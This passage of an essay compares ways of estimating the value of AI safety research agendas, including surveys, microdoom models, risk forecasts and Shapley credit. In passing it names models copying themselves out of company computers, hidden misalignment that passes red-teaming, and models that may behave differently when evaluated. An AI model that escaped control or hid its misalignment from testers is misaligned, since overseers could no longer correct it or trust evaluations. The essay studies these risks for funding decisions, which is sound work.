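O'Brien and colleagues say the small sample makes the results only a rough guide. The two-year limit also puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage. A respondent who strongly agrees that an area would "significantly" reduce risk could mean a reduction of 1 point or 10.

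The ratings also show only order, so multiplying them can produce an arbitrary ranking. On the survey's scale, work on preventing models from copying themselves out of a company's computers scores 11.00, just ahead of embedded agency. If the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, embedded agency would lead by 5.32 to 5.25 without any respondent changing an answer. The gap is tiny on both scales.

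### Models of impact

A more ambitious approach is to model how research lowers risk. In 2021 one group of researchers mapped the main arguments about catastrophic AI risk as a diagram of linked hypotheses and tried to add safety research to the diagram.

The group got furthest with a method of scalable oversight called iterated distillation and amplification, which trains an AI to imitate a person who has help from many copies of an earlier AI. In the diagram, the method works only if researchers finish it before advanced AI arrives, the resulting systems can compete with less safe ones, and the training objective is good. But the group didn't know how to represent partial success, or insights that would help another agenda after this one failed. For agent foundations, people disagreed even about what the disagreement was, so the group used a simplified placeholder. Interpretability didn't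 fit the diagram well because much of its value comes from helping other methods.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, chose a more modest unit, the quality-adjusted research year, for the cost-effectiveness models it commissioned in 2023. This is roughly a year's work by a typical research scientist on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The estimates included about 3,300 of these years per million dollars for a conference workshop and about 340 for a set of undergraduate stipends.

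Research years are easier to estimate than changes in the chance of catastrophe. But to compare agendas, someone must first decide how many hours of robustness research an hour of interpretability research is worth. The models take this exchange rate as an input, so they can't be used to estimate it.

The estimates also value research 20% less for each year of delay, partly because early work can shape a growing field. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better AI systems will be available to study, a research year today is worth less than three months of research then.

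*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses three simple models to estimate the value of an AI safety career in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 10,000 microdooms equal one percentage point of risk.

| Model | Main assumptions | Microdooms averted per career |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | A field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points | 49 |
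| Unequal contributions | The current 350 people cut the risk by 10 points, and 10% of them have 90% of the impact | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |
| Steady returns | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points | 10 |

These results depend largely on the assumed totals. The average of 286, for instance, is 10 points divided among 350 people. The models also treat theorists and red-teamers alike, so they can't rank agendas without a separate total for each agenda.

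One reader of the post liked the unit because it lets people compare projects without agreeing on how many people might live in the future. Another pointed out that people would still have to agree on how long the danger will last. A project that makes the next decade safer removes a large part of the total risk if AI is dangerous only for that decade, but a much smaller part if the danger lasts 1,000 years.

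In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written several years before its publication, NunoSempere (2026) guesses that the whole AI safety community has cut existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 points. That is 5 to 1,000 times less than the 10 points in the second microdoom model. Combined with guesses about the community's size and costs, it implies that cutting the risk by a hundredth of a point costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. An editor's note from SoGive, which commissioned the work, suggests that the true reduction could be more than 2 points.

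*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) presents a calculator that assumes the risk falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount of safety research doubles. The default is 5%, a figure suggested in an online comment. Hazem says the whole field's effect could be 0.03 points or 3 points, depending almost entirely on this percentage, which nobody has measured.

### Disagreement over the chance of catastrophe

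People who estimate a reduction in risk also need some idea of the initial risk. The best-known attempt to get experts to agree on this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The organisers brought together specialists in AI and other dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and paid them for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts.

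The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most over AI, and few people had changed their minds after months of discussion.

Short-term results haven't shown which group to trust. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The participants most and least worried about AI had also made fairly similar short-term predictions, so the outcomes could do little to show which of them forecast better.

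Answers in newer surveys also vary widely, partly because the questions cover different events. The table shows medians, except for the last two rows, which are averages.

| Respondents | Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
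| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Experts, 2025, with no new safeguards | Misaligned AI kills over a million people, or does comparable harm, by 2030 | About 17% |
| Experts, 2025, with practical safeguards | The same | 9% |

The first two figures are the tournament results that Hazem cites. The next two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which describes a survey from May and June 2026. The last two come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-round survey of 272 experts.

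The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of risk. A reader of the tournament announcement noted that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, many of whom had thought about the risks beforehand, but nobody had tested this.

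Saeri and colleagues come closest to using the formula, since they compare the risk with and without safeguards. The difference for misalignment is 8 points. But that figure covers everything companies and governments might do, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also found larger falls for some risks that started higher, and can't tell whether those risks are easier to reduce or had further to fall.

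People who disagree about the overall risk can still agree on how to rank agendas. Someone who thinks the danger is ten times smaller in both scenarios of the worked example would divide every risk reduction in the table by ten, and the order would stay the same. The overall level of risk matters more for deciding total spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified under most of the assumptions considered, even without counting the benefits to future generations, though the amount depends on how effective the spending is.

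In practice, though, people who disagree about the level of risk often also disagree about the kind of danger. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That expectation supports a lower risk estimate, but it also gives reason to expect visible failures, which favours red-teaming in the example.

### Credit for methods that work together

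The formula values one piece of work at a time, but safety methods often depend on each other. Suppose interpretability alone would cut the risk by 0.5 points, red-teaming alone by 1 point, and the two together by 3, because red-teamers could use knowledge of a model's internal workings to design better attacks.

| Order of counting | Credit to interpretability | Credit to red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
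| Interpretability first | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Red-teaming first | 2 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Interpretability looks four times as valuable if it comes second. Similarly, of the results for the two claims in the debate safety case, the one that arrived last seemed to contribute most.

The Shapley value credits each method with the risk reduction it adds, averaged over every possible order of adding the methods. The shares always add up to the total reduction, which prevents double counting, and two methods that add the same amount in every combination get equal shares. For example, if two methods would each cut the risk by 2 points, but only by catching the same failures, adding their separate effects would give 4 points when the true total is 2. The Shapley value gives each method 1 point.

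These rules are sensible for sharing credit, but a funder can't use them to decide what to pay for next. If red-teaming already has enough money, funding interpretability would cut the risk by another 2 points, not 1.25.

The shares also depend on how people divide up the work. If interpretability and red-teaming would cut the risk by 2 points together but not at all alone, each gets 1 point. If two teams then split the interpretability work and both are essential, the three contributors get equal shares, and interpretability's total rises to 1.33 points without any extra research.

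Calculating Shapley values also requires an estimate for every combination of contributors. Four agendas have 16 combinations, including the one with no research. NunoSempere describes Shapley values as "even more impossible" to measure than the results of a randomised trial, because researchers would need to compare many alternative worlds. As a rough substitute, NunoSempere suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires.

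### Research that raises the risk

Safety research can also have negative value. For example, a developer might be withholding a model that would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if released. New research reduces that chance to 8% but convinces the developer that it is only 1%, so the developer releases the model. The research made the model safer, but by leading to its release, it raised the risk of the model causing a catastrophe from zero to 8%.

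False confidence would also change the worked example. A developer might release a model with hidden misalignment because red-teaming found no problems. Red-teaming might then add 1 point of risk in the hidden scenario instead of removing 0.1. In that case, it would reduce risk more than interpretability only if the chance of visible misalignment were above 58%, and it would increase risk overall if that chance were below a third.

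Safety research can also speed up AI development. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, argued that much past safety work did harm by making AI easier to sell. He thought researchers should have done more theoretical work that doesn't directly help companies build products. Critch worried that some theory could also do harm, because a better understanding of how agents make decisions could help someone build a powerful system with bad aims. He thought agent foundations results were probably beneficial when applied to areas such as interpretability and fairness, but was less sure about using them to make AI more capable.

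The harm can also be indirect. NunoSempere notes that people concerned about AI risk were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted competitors. The range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion includes only the positive effects of technical research, so it excludes such harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the field's optimism, went further in a reply to Hazem. He argued that it is very hard for safety work to have no effect, because even nonsense distracts people, and that all the difficulty is in making the effect positive. This seems too strong, since many papers are probably too obscure to distract anyone. But his argument raises a serious problem for any ranking, because a large estimated effect is a reason for caution if nobody knows whether it is good or bad.

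Neither Dickens nor Yudkowsky measured the harm. Dickens doubted that adding a chance of harm to Hazem's calculator would help much, and advised people not to start a safety career until they could explain why earlier work had been harmful and how they would avoid repeating the mistake.

### Explicit guesses and hidden ones

Defenders of these estimates usually argue that funders can't avoid making them. A funder who accepts the risk reductions in the worked example and chooses red-teaming is acting as if the chance of visible misalignment were above 44%, whether or not anyone writes the number down. Writing it down lets other people challenge it.

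Hazem's calculator originally used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to a forecasting group called Samotsvety. The result was that an early-career researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5 million a year to highly effective charities. Nearly six weeks later, a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the figure.

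A reader could find this mistake only because the number was public, which supports the defence. But the main input was too low by a factor of 33, and readers had praised the analysis without noticing anything odd about the answer. When a charity estimate is that far off, someone can usually compare it with results, but here there were none. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

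A reader of the microdoom post raised another difficulty, citing Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take an estimate of expected value literally, even if it is unbiased. He thought an uncertain estimate should move them only a little from what they would otherwise expect.

Adjusting estimates for their uncertainty can reverse a ranking. Suppose a funder expects a typical project to avert 10 microdooms, give or take 10. One project is estimated to avert 300, give or take 300, and another 30, give or take 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard adjustment averages the funder's expectation with each project's estimate, weighting each figure by one divided by the square of its margin of error. The first project's value falls from 300 to about 10.3 microdooms and the second's from 30 to 20, so the second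 project now ranks higher.

The adjustment depends on another guess, the value of a typical project. It also requires honest margins of error, which the 700-fold range in NunoSempere's estimate suggests would often be huge.

NunoSempere proposes a less demanding use for the numbers. Funders could set two prices for reducing risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, then pay eagerly below the lower price and refuse above the higher one. The suggested prices are about $5.4 million and $3 billion. They would identify extreme cases, but nearly all of the estimated range for technical safety research lies between them, so funders couldn't use them to decide whether to fund it, let alone which agenda to prefer.

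Explicit numbers are more useful for finding which uncertainty matters most. In the worked example, a funder who puts the chance of visible misalignment at 50% should choose red-teaming, which has an expected risk reduction of 1.05 points. If the funder could learn which scenario was true before choosing an agenda, the expected reduction would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1.75 points. Learning which is true is therefore worth up to 0.7 points. On these invented figures, the funder might do better to pay first for research on whether misaligned models hide their behaviour, such as work on evaluation awareness, if that research is cheap and likely to give a clear answer.
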